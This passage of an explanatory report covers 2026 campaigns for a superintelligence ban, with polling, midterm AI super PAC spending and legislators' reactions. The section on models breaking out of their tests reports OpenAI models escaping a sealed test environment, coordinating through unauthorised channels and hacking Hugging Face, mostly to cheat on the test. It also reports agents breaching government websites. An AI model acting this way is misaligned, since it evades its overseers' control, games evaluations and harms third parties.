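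ControlAI has since tried to fill that gap. Its founder, Miotti, writes in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk* that the group has shared a draft bill with offices in both parties that would ban superintelligence and leave other AI development alone. By its own count, ControlAI has given more than 100 briefings to members of Congress and their staff since mid-2025. Only 18 members had taken part by the spring of 2026, so most of these meetings were with staff. The group opposes data centre moratoriums because they do not address extinction risk, which puts it at odds with Sanders on one of his two main proposals. It has not published a list of American supporters comparable to the British one, and it is hard to say whether the briefings influenced Sanders's bill.

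In Canada, a former safety scientist from Bengio's research group has briefed a much larger share of the legislature, more than 135 of about 430 MPs and senators since July 2025. He gives his name as Samuel and describes the work in *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!* (Ishual, 2026). A public statement followed in June 2026, and by late November more than 40 parliamentarians supported it. They make up over 9 percent of the parliament, compared with about 6 percent of Westminster for the British statement in May. If all of them attended a briefing, about 30 percent of those he briefed have signed, close to García Martínez's rate in her first months.

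Miotti also says this work led to a series of hearings on AI in the Canadian Parliament. Connor Leahy, who directs ControlAI's American work, told the House of Commons ethics committee that the most important thing was to "fully arrest" the development of superintelligence. Rules for technologies with both safe and dangerous uses could come afterwards, he said in testimony published by openparliament.ca. Other witnesses included Miotti, Samuel, and people from the Future of Life Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which also warn about superintelligence. Miotti lists only witnesses from his own side, so his account leaves unclear whether the committee also heard good objections.

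### Should campaigners say how bad they think it is?

Before ControlAI published its British statement, several MPs and staff told García Martínez that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction", but more than 100 parliamentarians did. Orpheus had been more cautious in 2023, mentioning loss of control as one of several dangers, and later thought that risk deserved more emphasis.

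Nate Soares, who heads MIRI, argues that this kind of caution usually backfires. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he writes that listeners notice when someone seems ashamed of a belief and treat the belief accordingly. He recalls a dinner with an elected official. He had urged the other guests to speak their minds, but they would only say that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence could wipe out humanity, and that the process might start within three years.

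Soares thinks mild proposals can also make the warning look insincere. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would more or less have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He asks why its supporters were asking for paperwork if they really feared that everyone would die. He believes politicians saw the bill as an ordinary attempt to regulate a young industry and opposed it for ordinary reasons.

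His best evidence is the response to a blunt book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He and Eliezer Yudkowsky asked roughly seven national security professionals to endorse it, and five praised it strongly. But unlike legislators, endorsers do not have to vote on anything. Most of the elected officials he approached declined to comment, and the members of Congress who praised the book in private would not do so publicly.

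One reader who replied to *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* thought a stronger SB 1047 would have been even less likely to pass, because it would have been easier to attack and would have won over none of its opponents. Soares did not really dispute this. He recalled expecting his version to be less likely to pass but to do more good for the public debate. Their disagreement was partly about what a bill is for. A legislator who wants a law this year has reason to soften the bill, while one who expects it to fail anyway may prefer to make the argument they believe.

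The same critic thought Washington had become more receptive almost entirely because AI had improved. Soares replied that staff were already receptive when he met them in the summer of 2023, and that demonstrations of AI systems cheating had mattered at least as much as the systems' growing abilities. The critic also warned against treating a disputed claim as obvious, because listeners who disagree may feel that the speaker thinks they are stupid. Soares agreed. He uses "courage" to mean stating the problem plainly, which a person can do politely and without pretending that everyone agrees.

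Another objection came from a commenter who put the risk of catastrophe closer to 25 percent than to 90. At those odds, they argued, a badly designed halt could leave the world worse off, so they could not honestly tell a legislator that development should simply stop. They compared the situation to that of Iranian leftists who agreed that the Shah had to go and then got a government they had not wanted. If people say exactly what they believe, some will recommend something weaker than a halt.

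A campaigner at PauseAI, a group that calls for a pause, once expected people who joined over less alarming issues, such as copyright, to start worrying about extinction later. After about a year of soul-searching, this person gave up on the idea and now thinks campaigners should lead with the risk of extinction. One reason was that recruiting people through other issues had proved harder than expected. When the organisers of a Facebook group of 80,000 artists opposed to generative AI shared PauseAI's material, nobody responded.

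García Martínez's experience partly supports Soares. Her statement kept the frightening word, but it attributed the warning to famous scientists and executives, so members could sign without claiming to know that AI might kill everyone. ControlAI also never offered a milder statement to a similar group of members, so there is no way to know how many more would have signed without the word. Finding out would require testing different wordings on similar groups, which researchers have so far done mainly with voters.

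## Do voters push legislators toward a halt?

Constituents' emails produced few of the signatures that ControlAI collected in Britain, but voters can influence legislators without writing to them. A legislator who reads a poll or sees a colleague lose a seat may change position to avoid losing their own. This influence can lead to a halt only if enough voters want one and care about it when they vote, and if legislators know it.

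### What voters think of AI

Most American and British adults think AI is moving too fast. In an AP-NORC poll from October 2026, 64 percent of American adults said so, 27 percent thought the speed about right and 8 percent thought it too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans chose "too fast". *UK Compass*, a survey with an effective sample of 2,774 adults, puts the British figure at 65 percent.

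Voters held these opinions long before anyone introduced a bill. In August 2023, 72 percent of 1,001 American voters wanted to slow AI down and 8 percent wanted to speed it up, according to Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*. The next month, 63 percent of 1,118 people said regulation should actively prevent superintelligence, as Vox's *AI that’s smarter than humans?* reports. Hardly any legislators supported a halt then. Public opinion alone therefore can't explain why the bills appeared in 2026, though it may have reassured sponsors who had other reasons to act.

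Americans give very different answers about whether AI threatens human survival depending on how pollsters ask. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73 percent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), when Politico asked 2,064 American adults on 13–15 September how large the risk was, 17 percent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent a moderate one, a total of 63 percent. In October, an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll found that 33 percent saw a high risk of extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

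These results are consistent, because someone who thinks extinction is unlikely can still be concerned about it. A question about concern therefore gets the highest percentage. In an earlier YouGov survey of 1,287 adults in Britain, 75 percent said they were concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity, but only 29 percent were very concerned.

Many people who worry about extinction worry more about other risks from AI. Quinnipiac found that 52 percent were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent about AI agents doing so on their own. In the Ipsos poll, 73 percent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, and 65 percent saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs.

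Polls also conflict on whether younger or older people are more worried. AP-NORC and Ipsos both found more concern among people under 30 than among older people. A June survey by the AI Policy Institute, a think tank, found the reverse, with 41 percent of voters aged 18 to 34 more concerned than excited, compared with 73 percent of those 65 and over. The questions differed, and the institute used panels that people choose to join, which may attract young people who like technology. The conflict matters to legislators because older people vote more reliably.

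### How many people want a halt?

The same June survey gives the clearest evidence that support for a halt depends on the alternative. In *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute reports asking 1,007 likely voters to choose between pairs of policies. One policy was a ban, in effect a moratorium, on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe. It won easily against no regulation but lost badly to mandatory safety standards.

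The September polls vary almost as much. In Quinnipiac's poll, which offered four options, 30 percent of respondents wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, 47 percent wanted them to slow down, 14 percent preferred the current pace and 5 percent wanted a faster one, according to El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*. Politico offered only a pause or continued development. Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the Sanders-Casar bill itself, and 68 percent supported it, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*.

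| American poll, 2026 | What people could choose | For a halt | Main alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June | Temporary ban, or mandatory safety standards | 21% | 66% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September | Stop, slow down, keep the pace, or speed up | 30% | 47% (slow down) |
| Politico, September | Pause to reduce risks, or continue | 48% | 31% |
| AI Policy Institute, June | Temporary ban, or no regulation | 63% | 17% |
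| Data for Progress, September | Support or oppose the Sanders–Casar bill | 68% | 25% |
| AI Policy Institute, June | Agree or disagree that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show control | 82% | 8% |

Three of these figures come from one survey over two days, so a change in public mood cannot explain the difference between 21 and 82 percent. People tend to agree with a sensible-sounding statement when they aren't offered a competing one. The statement that 82 percent accepted also describes a moratorium, read literally, yet most of the same sample preferred standards when that was an option. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), which reports a September survey of 2,051 people, similarly concludes that Americans want to slow development without stopping it.

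British polls show a similar pattern. Among the six countries in the Politico poll, Britain had the highest support for a pause, at 51 percent, according to Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026) reports a sample of more than 2,000 people in each country. In a September survey by the polling firm Opinium, 37 percent of British adults wanted to pause the most powerful systems until stronger safeguards exist, and 18 percent wanted to stop development altogether, according to LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*. Together, 55 percent wanted some kind of halt, but only about a third of them wanted it to be permanent.

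Supporters and opponents of a halt can both quote these polls honestly. The AI Policy Institute interprets the 63 percent more as a rejection of having no rules than as a wish for prohibition. But Congress has passed no binding safety standards for advanced AI, so a member voting on a halt may in practice be choosing between that bill and nothing, in which case the higher figures are the relevant ones. Opponents could change this by offering standards as an alternative, which the polls suggest would take away most of the public support for a halt, including much of it from people who are sincerely worried.

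Data for Progress also combined a temporary pause and a permanent ban in one question. Legislators therefore can't tell from the result which one voters liked, even though much of the disagreement among people who fear superintelligence is about whether a ban should ever end.

### How many people vote on AI?

Voters can support a halt without considering it when they vote. Political scientists call the weight people give an issue its salience, and for AI it has been low. When Emerson College Polling asked 1,100 likely voters in July 2026 for their top issue, the leading answers were threats to democracy (28 percent), the economy (27 percent), immigration (16 percent) and healthcare (13 percent) (*Opposition to data centers growing*, 2026).

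AI had not risen far among voters' priorities by the election. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, cites an October poll by the New York Times and Siena in which less than 1 percent of voters called AI and data centres the most important issue in their vote for Congress. In a Gallup poll, AI and data centres ranked tenth of eleven issues, ahead of only climate change.

Cato also reports that 55 percent of voters in Ohio, 57 percent in Texas and 53 percent in Mississippi called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor. The wording of the question matters here too, because people can name only one most important issue but can call everything on a list a major factor. Those who did so for AI were also more likely to vote Democratic. AI may have led them to vote that way, or Democrats may have been more willing to say that it mattered.

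A small group can still decide a close race. If 1 percent of voters switch from one candidate to the other, the gap changes by two percentage points, because one side loses what the other gains. So even if fewer than 1 percent vote mainly on AI, they could decide a seat that was within two points. They could do little in a safe seat, and most seats are safe. Legislators in safe seats have more to fear from a primary, where fewer people vote and a committed minority counts for more.

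Neither American party has a settled advantage on AI. AP-NORC found that few people trusted either party more than the other on it, though 67 percent disapproved of Trump's performance on it. In the Data for Progress poll, 63 percent of Republicans supported the Sanders–Casar bill, so a Republican legislator who backed a halt would probably have more trouble with party leaders and donors than with Republican voters.

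### Which messages make people act?

Campaigners can try to raise salience, but they disagree about whether talking about extinction helps. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 to see which would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Three messages addressed each of six themes: children, extinction, inequality, jobs, mental health, and weapons of mass destruction.

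Each person answered 15 questions. Every question showed four messages at random and asked for the most and the least compelling, so a person saw each message about three times (15 × 4 ÷ 18). In its simplest form, the score for a message is

(times people chose it as most compelling − times people chose it as least compelling) ÷ times people saw it.

Messages about jobs had the highest average score, followed closely by messages about children. The three messages about children scored about equally well, while scores within other themes varied more. Extinction scored lowest overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

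Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle with dangers unlike anything they have experienced. They acknowledge that they have not tested these explanations on AI. The scores are also relative, because every question has one winner and one loser, so some theme must come last even if all six persuade people. Choosing a message in a survey is also much easier than contacting a representative. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely saw them as a reason for political action, because they thought it was up to them to retrain.

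The test also came before the warnings of September 2026. That month, almost one in four people in Opinium's British survey said they had stopped using AI or were using it less because of warnings that it could threaten humanity. People may exaggerate such changes, and using a chatbot less does not mean they will vote differently. Still, the finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that most people avoid thinking about the subject.

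The result is consistent with García Martínez's success with a statement that mentions extinction. She had time to explain the statement to people whose job is to consider national dangers, whereas people see an advertisement for a few seconds and may be worried about rent.

### What laws do these worries lead to?

If jobs and children get people's attention, supporters of a halt have to hope that this attention spreads to superintelligence. Jobs are probably the best starting point. A system that exceeds people at most cognitive tasks would threaten most office work almost by definition, so preventing it would protect those jobs. But a halt would not protect anyone whose work existing AI can already do.

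Other laws would address the worry about jobs more directly than a halt. According to King's College London, 57 percent of Britons expect AI to cause widespread unemployment. YouGov found that 47 percent would support a tax on AI and 20 percent would oppose it. A tax could pay for retraining or benefits while development continues, and it would give the government a financial interest in the industry's growth.

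Concern about electricity bills is only loosely related to superintelligence. RealClearPolling's *Plurality of Americans Want Data Center Construction Halted* reports that 18 percent named water use as a major concern about data centres and 18 percent named energy, while 14 percent said their main concern was AI itself. In March 2026 the White House announced that companies including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had promised to build their own energy infrastructure so that households would not pay for it. If they keep that promise, they will resolve the complaint about bills and can still train larger models.

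The AI Policy Institute found that opposition to data centres is also conditional. Fifty-seven percent of voters preferred a ban to a local data centre with no AI rules, but support for the ban fell to 38 percent when the data centre came with safety requirements and job protections.

Worries about children could lead to narrow or broad regulation of AI. After reports of teenagers who killed themselves following conversations with chatbots, legislators might set an age limit and do nothing more. Or they might require testing before release, independent audits and legal liability, which would also apply to more dangerous systems. Trippenbach and colleagues hope for the second outcome and compare it to environmental policy, where separate worries about air, wildlife and energy eventually became one political cause. They accept that campaigns could stop at shallow measures. Even the broader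 measures would fall short of a halt, but an agency that tests models would have the staff and legal powers to enforce one.

Some politicians connect data centres to the wider dangers of AI for voters. William Lawrence won the Democratic nomination for a House seat in Michigan partly by appealing to fears about data centres, according to Common Dreams. When AI researchers began warning publicly about extinction in September, he called for a pause on both data centres and the development of AI models. Voters drawn to him by worries about a planned data centre would then also have heard about bioweapons and rogue AI.

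### Do legislators know what voters want?

Legislators can only respond to opinions they have heard about. Daniel Butler and David Nickerson tested this in New Mexico in the summer of 2008, when the governor called a special session to consider his spending proposals. They surveyed 10,690 residents about the proposals, then sent a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results for their own districts. In *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?* (2011), they report that the legislators who received the results were much more likely to vote in line with their constituents.

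Legislators were randomly selected to receive the information, so this is strong evidence that it changed votes. Such information may change fewer votes on a halt. New Mexico's legislators were unpaid and had few staff, so they probably knew less about local opinion than a member of Congress with a pollster does. Party leaders and industry would also put more pressure on legislators over a ban on superintelligence than over spending proposals in a special session.

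Legislators can badly misjudge their voters' views. In 2014, David Broockman and Christopher Skovron asked 3,765 state legislative politicians to estimate their constituents' support for policies on nine issues. In *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (2018), they found that politicians from both parties greatly overestimated support for conservative policies, Republicans more than Democrats. In an earlier survey by the same researchers, conservative politicians were wrong by more than 20 percentage points on average.

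Broockman and Skovron think legislators may misjudge voters because of who contacts them. Republican citizens had been especially likely to contact legislators, who may have taken them for typical voters. On AI, a legislator could underestimate voters' worry after hearing mostly from technology companies, or overestimate it after getting hundreds of emails written with a campaign's online tool. The error may therefore not favour the same side as it did in 2014.

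An experiment like New Mexico's could show in which direction legislators misjudge their constituents' views on AI, but national polls are too small to supply the district-level data. A survey of 2,000 Americans includes, on average, fewer than five people from each House district. The result would also depend on the question chosen, since accurate polls of the same district could find that a fifth of people want a halt or that four-fifths do.

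### What the AI industry's money did in the midterms

The November 2026 midterms tested whether AI could cost American politicians their seats. Two networks of super PACs, which can spend unlimited money on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates, took opposite sides on AI regulation, though neither campaigns for a halt. Public First wants stricter regulation and gets money from Dario Amodei and other advocates of AI safety. (It is separate from the London polling firm of the same name, which ran Politico's survey.) Leading the Future wants light federal regulation, and its backers include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

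According to NDTV Profit (2026), Public First spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates for Congress won (59 percent). Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won (85 percent), with two races still undecided at the time. These win rates are weak evidence of which side voters preferred, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats.

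If a group backs 40 candidates who each have a 97 percent chance of winning and eight who each have an even chance, about 43 of the 48 should win (40 × 0.97 + 8 × 0.5) even if the group's money has no effect. To judge the spending, one would need to know how each candidate would have done without it.

The general election was also a poor test of the money's influence. The two networks put $50.7 million into the primaries and then mostly stopped spending, according to an analysis of election filings by The Intercept, summarised in HR NEWS (2026). By late October, only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

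Donors also cannot be sure that the candidates they help elect will vote their way. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida and publicly supported state AI rules that the group's funders oppose. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the network's main beneficiaries in the House races, wants federal guardrails. Donors may still value access to these politicians, since blocking a bill takes fewer allies than passing one.

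### Alex Bores's defeat

Leading the Future chose its first target, Alex Bores, to make a point. Bores, a member of New York's state assembly, had written the RAISE Act, the state's law on advanced AI, and was running in a Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. The network spent about $8.2 million against him and Public First spent about $13.2 million for him, according to HR NEWS figures based on election filings. NDTV Profit puts the amounts at $8 million and $15 million.

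Bores lost on 23 June. With 85 percent of the vote counted, he had 35 percent and Micah Lasher had 39.1 percent. Legislators thinking of sponsoring a strict AI bill might read too much into this loss, because Lasher had other advantages. The governor and the retiring incumbent endorsed Lasher, and a super PAC backed by Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million supporting him. Bores also had more AI money behind him than against him. Nobody can say whether Bores would have won if both networks had stayed out, and some observers thought the attacks helped him by letting him run against the industry.

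The victory hurt Leading the Future. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI employees objected so strongly after the race that Brockman dropped a planned $25 million donation. In October, Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, distanced himself from it. The network had meant to show legislators that opposing the industry would hurt them, but legislators also saw that a colleague under attack could attract even more money from the other side.

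### Did opposing the industry win votes?

On election day, 43 cities voted to restrict data centres. This was the closest thing to a direct vote on AI, although Cato points out that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio and that they ranged from outright bans to zoning and approval rules. Residents could vote for a restriction because of noise, water or electricity bills without having an opinion on superintelligence. The restrictions may also move construction elsewhere, and Cato mentions a $15 billion Google expansion in Malaysia.

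Candidates who attacked the industry did well. In *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*, Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) describe how Sherrod Brown in Ohio and Gina Hinojosa in Texas used unease about data centres to defeat Republican incumbents. In South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points, a super PAC close to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million to defend Senator Darline Graham, but she lost to Annie Andrews, who had campaigned for stronger protections for children online.

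This evidence is hard to interpret because Democrats won almost everywhere. Voters who were angry about the cost of living would have helped Brown, Hinojosa and Andrews whatever the candidates said about AI. The money for Graham arrived in the last weeks because her seat already looked vulnerable, so her defeat doesn't show that the money hurt her. A better test would be whether Democrats who attacked the industry outperformed their districts' past voting by more than similar Democrats who did not.

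Several of the people who say AI decided races have an interest in saying so. Bores wants his loss to look like the industry's mistake, and Brad Carson, who helps run Public First, has donors to satisfy. Greta Joynes, a Republican technology lobbyist, has less reason to support their claim. She told Miller and colleagues that AI and data centres were certainly a factor and that the Republican message about beating China had not resonated.

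Cato is probably right that AI decided few races, since few voters ranked it first. But the election weakened the idea that opposing AI companies is politically dangerous, because many candidates did it and won, and Graham lost despite the industry's money. That may be enough for legislators who already wanted to act. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects members to fear voters on this issue much more than the industry's spending.

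Jacquez was talking about safeguards and regulation. None of the winning campaigns that Miller and colleagues describe centered on a ban on superintelligence. On election night, though, Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia accused technology billionaires of building bunkers while warning that their own products could cause human extinction.

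## Did incidents and insiders' warnings move legislators more than campaigning did?

Voters already wanted to slow AI down in 2023, so something else must explain why legislators began proposing bans in 2026. The three main possible explanations are that AI models had broken into other organisations' computers, that people who build AI had said publicly that it frightened them, and that campaigners had been briefing legislators since late 2024. We would expect something different from each explanation.

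| Explanation | When legislators would move | Which legislators would move | What they would propose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | Within days of a disclosure | Those who work on security, in any party, whether or not anyone had briefed them | Testing, reporting and shutdown rules |
| Insiders' warnings | After a prominent statement or resignation, even with no new incident | Those who trust the industry more than its critics | Whatever the insiders ask for, or an inquiry |
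| Campaigning | Gradually, starting before the incidents | Those whom campaigners had briefed, and their colleagues | The campaigners' own text |

### Models that broke out of their tests

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with fewer safeguards than it puts on its products. The models reached the internet from an environment that OpenAI had tried to seal off, worked together through unauthorised channels, and broke into Hugging Face, mostly to try to cheat on the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls this a "warning shot" and describes dangerous actions "that no human directed". Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI said on 21 July that its models were responsible.

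Anthropic made a similar announcement about a week later, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development* (2026). British government testers then told OpenAI about 19 events in which models had exceeded the limits of an exercise. Two involved an OpenAI model and the other 17 involved another lab's.

Some incidents took months to become public. On 4 September, Reuters revealed that OpenAI agents had hacked a German website in May and that company officials had known for weeks (Irwin, 2026, *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*). Three weeks later, the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health website in June. Global News reports that OpenAI had told Australia on 10 September, in an email to a department's generic address. The companies therefore had some control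 over when legislators learned of incidents and could react to them.

The July incident hurt nobody, so people could draw different lessons from it. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, said his company had used AI to defend itself. He thought the biggest danger was that only a few companies or countries would have powerful AI, and he recommended open-source models, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026). That recommendation is almost the opposite of a halt, but Delangue has a commercial interest in it because his company makes its money from hosting such models.

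### An attack by people using AI

Human attackers apparently used AI as a tool in the late November attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions. LBC's *Cyber attack on DWP was 'AI-enabled', says Burnham* reports that the department took pension and benefit services offline as a precaution, some for more than 48 hours, and brought in 600 extra staff to answer phones. The government has not named the attackers or the AI tools. International Business Times' *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026) reports that, according to Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, attackers in other recent cases exploited old weaknesses, and AI made their attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent.

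This attack seems to have helped change Andy Burnham's mind about AI in general, although a ban on superintelligence would not have stopped it, because existing tools were enough. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (2026) cites the Financial Times, which thought AI had been "largely peripheral" for him in July, and Tom Ough of UnHerd, who credits the change to both the attack and the letter from the AI Security Institute. The letter arrived the weekend after the attack, so nobody can tell how much each contributed.

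### Warnings from people who build AI

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. He told the Wall Street Journal that things could be out of control by the end of 2027.

Two senior Anthropic researchers publicly agreed with much of this, according to International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction* (2026). Evan Hubinger put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10 percent, but thought current models posed relatively little risk. Samuel Marks wrote that more senior people in AI companies tend to worry more.

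Dario Amodei followed on 12 September with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and because the Hugging Face incident had alarmed him. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, then coordinating the pace of development among companies in democracies, and finally seeking agreement with authoritarian governments. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support.

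Amodei and Altman repeated their warnings at the UN Security Council on 23 September, the day Sanders and Casar introduced their bill. Altman said AI laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone. Amodei asked for a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing, and a way to report serious incidents internationally, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reports that the scientist Yoshua Bengio told the council the dangers were "real and imminent".

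None of these executives asked for a halt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that AI has great benefits, that people can build it safely, and that authoritarian states must not get there first. Some employees went much further than their employers. Swante Scholz of Google DeepMind, who endorsed the American bill, thought existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path.

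The insiders therefore gave legislators a better reason to worry than to support a ban. If a member quotes Amodei on the danger, an opponent will probably respond by citing the remedy he prefers to a ban.

### Do the warnings serve the companies?

Some people already suspect that talk of extinction is advertising. Karpf (2026) adds in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. The company was also preparing to go public and telling investors about a potential $30 trillion market. A slowdown that preserved the companies' current ranking would benefit the leader. Karpf's main objection is that he doubts the industry should regulate itself, and this applies even if Amodei is sincere.

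Charlie Bullock, of the policy group LawAI, agreed with much of the second essay but said the only federal bill Anthropic had promoted was an industry draft from October. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), that draft would have overridden some state AI laws and let the government block a dangerous model only when catastrophic harm was imminent. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, two researchers at the AI Futures Project, worried that Amodei's rules would let companies continue dangerously with official approval.

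Coxon denied that his warning was a "marketing stunt", and he gave up his job to make it. Amodei can point out that Anthropic has accepted outside evaluators and delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The employees' endorsements of the Sanders–Casar bill are even harder to explain as marketing, because the bill could shut down their employers' main projects and send people in their line of work to prison.

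Self-interest seems to explain the rules that executives ask for better than it explains the fears they describe. Bullock suggests a fair test, which is to draft the strong federal bill that Amodei's essay describes and see whether Anthropic supports it.

### What changed after July

Some legislators were active well before the incidents. Hawley and Blumenthal had their testing bill, Sanders had proposed his data centre moratorium, and Sobel had tried to pass his shutdown amendment. By one count from mid-2026, 40 members of Congress had publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control, up from a handful in early 2023.

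| Dates in 2026 | What became public | What politicians did |
|---|---|---|
| 21–23 July | OpenAI's part in the Hugging Face break-in | Lieu and Moran unveiled the AI Kill Switch Act |
| 26 August–4 September | OpenAI's full report, and the hacking of the German website | Sanders and Casar announced their ban |
| 8–11 September | Coxon's resignation | Sobel introduced his bill, dozens of members of Congress promoted proposals, and more than 70 MPs and peers backed Sobel |
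| 12–16 September | Amodei's first essay | Senate Democrats' leader asked for a classified briefing, and ten House members asked for faster action |
| 26–30 November | The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, and the AI Security Institute's letter | Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI |

The July incident had a quick but narrow effect at first. Its disclosure brought "fresh calls for curbs" (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company’s Systems by Mistake*, 2026). Two days later, Lieu and Moran unveiled a bill to let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, 2026). They had probably been working on it already, and Lieu had been worried about extinction for years. Six weeks after the disclosure, Irwin found Congress occupied with other things and the Senate away until 14 September.

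Coxon's resignation got a much bigger response within a day. Ro Khanna called for a regulator like those for nuclear energy and aviation, the Florida Republican Anna Paulina Luna proposed a special session of Congress on AI, and Senator Chris Van Hollen wanted urgent talks with China. The Wall Street Journal counted dozens of lawmakers with new proposals, in a report that Hindustan Times carried as *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*. On 11 September, Solender (2026) quoted a House Democrat who wanted to act "with urgency" in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*. The summer recess doesn't fully explain the earlier quiet, since several senators spoke out while the Senate was still away.

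Insiders had warned politicians about AI for years, but Congress did not respond to them as it did to Coxon. Sam Silverman, a policy adviser, told the Journal that most politicians were hearing from an AI researcher for the first time. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate commerce committee, read Coxon's whole thread and called it highly concerning. It reminded him that Musk, on Cruz's podcast the previous year, had put the odds of AI destroying humanity at 10 to 20 percent. In 2025, Amodei had given a one-in-four chance of things going "really, really badly", according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards team at Anthropic, had resigned in February with a warning that the "world is in peril".

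The difference may be that Coxon's warning came after the break-ins. Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack around the time he resigned, seven weeks after the disclosure. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) links their letters to concern about AI eluding human control. According to Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike'*, the ten House members, led by Don Beyer, did not call the attack a turning point until 16 September. Coxon seems to have made legislators take a two-month-old incident more seriously, though OpenAI's full report and the news about the German website probably helped.

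### Had policymakers noticed the wrong danger?

Shortly before OpenAI's disclosure, some people who brief governments were arguing that policymakers had started paying attention to AI but were worried about the wrong risks. A powerful new Anthropic model had got officials interested in cyberattacks, but most of them did not go on to consider losing control of AI. Others concentrated on child safety, bias or deepfakes. Of the 1,534 submissions organisations sent to a UN consultation on governing AI, about 7 percent raised loss of control and fewer than 1 percent discussed extinction.

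On this view, an incident has little effect unless people already believe that such an event would mean AI is dangerous, recognise it quickly when it happens, and see an obvious next step. Otherwise, experts argue about what it meant until people lose interest.

Later events partly bear this out. The July break-in was both a cyberattack and a loss of control, and legislators responded to different parts of it. The Lieu–Moran bill is about being able to stop a model. Beyer's group emphasised threats to critical infrastructure, while Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Democratic senator, hoped to advance a bill on nuclear and biological threats that AI makes possible. People are already using AI in cyberattacks, so it is a little unfair to call these the wrong risks. But a legislator who worries only about attackers has little reason to support a halt and may want better AI for defence.

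### How much credit do campaigners deserve?

Neither Coxon nor Amodei can have caused the two proposed bans. Sanders announced his five days before Coxon resigned, and Sobel introduced his on the day of the resignation, in a slot he must have arranged earlier. The July incident could have prompted both, but Sobel was already working with ControlAI before it happened. When the incidents came, Britain already had a willing sponsor and a group able to draft a bill. Campaigners' role in the American bill is less clear.

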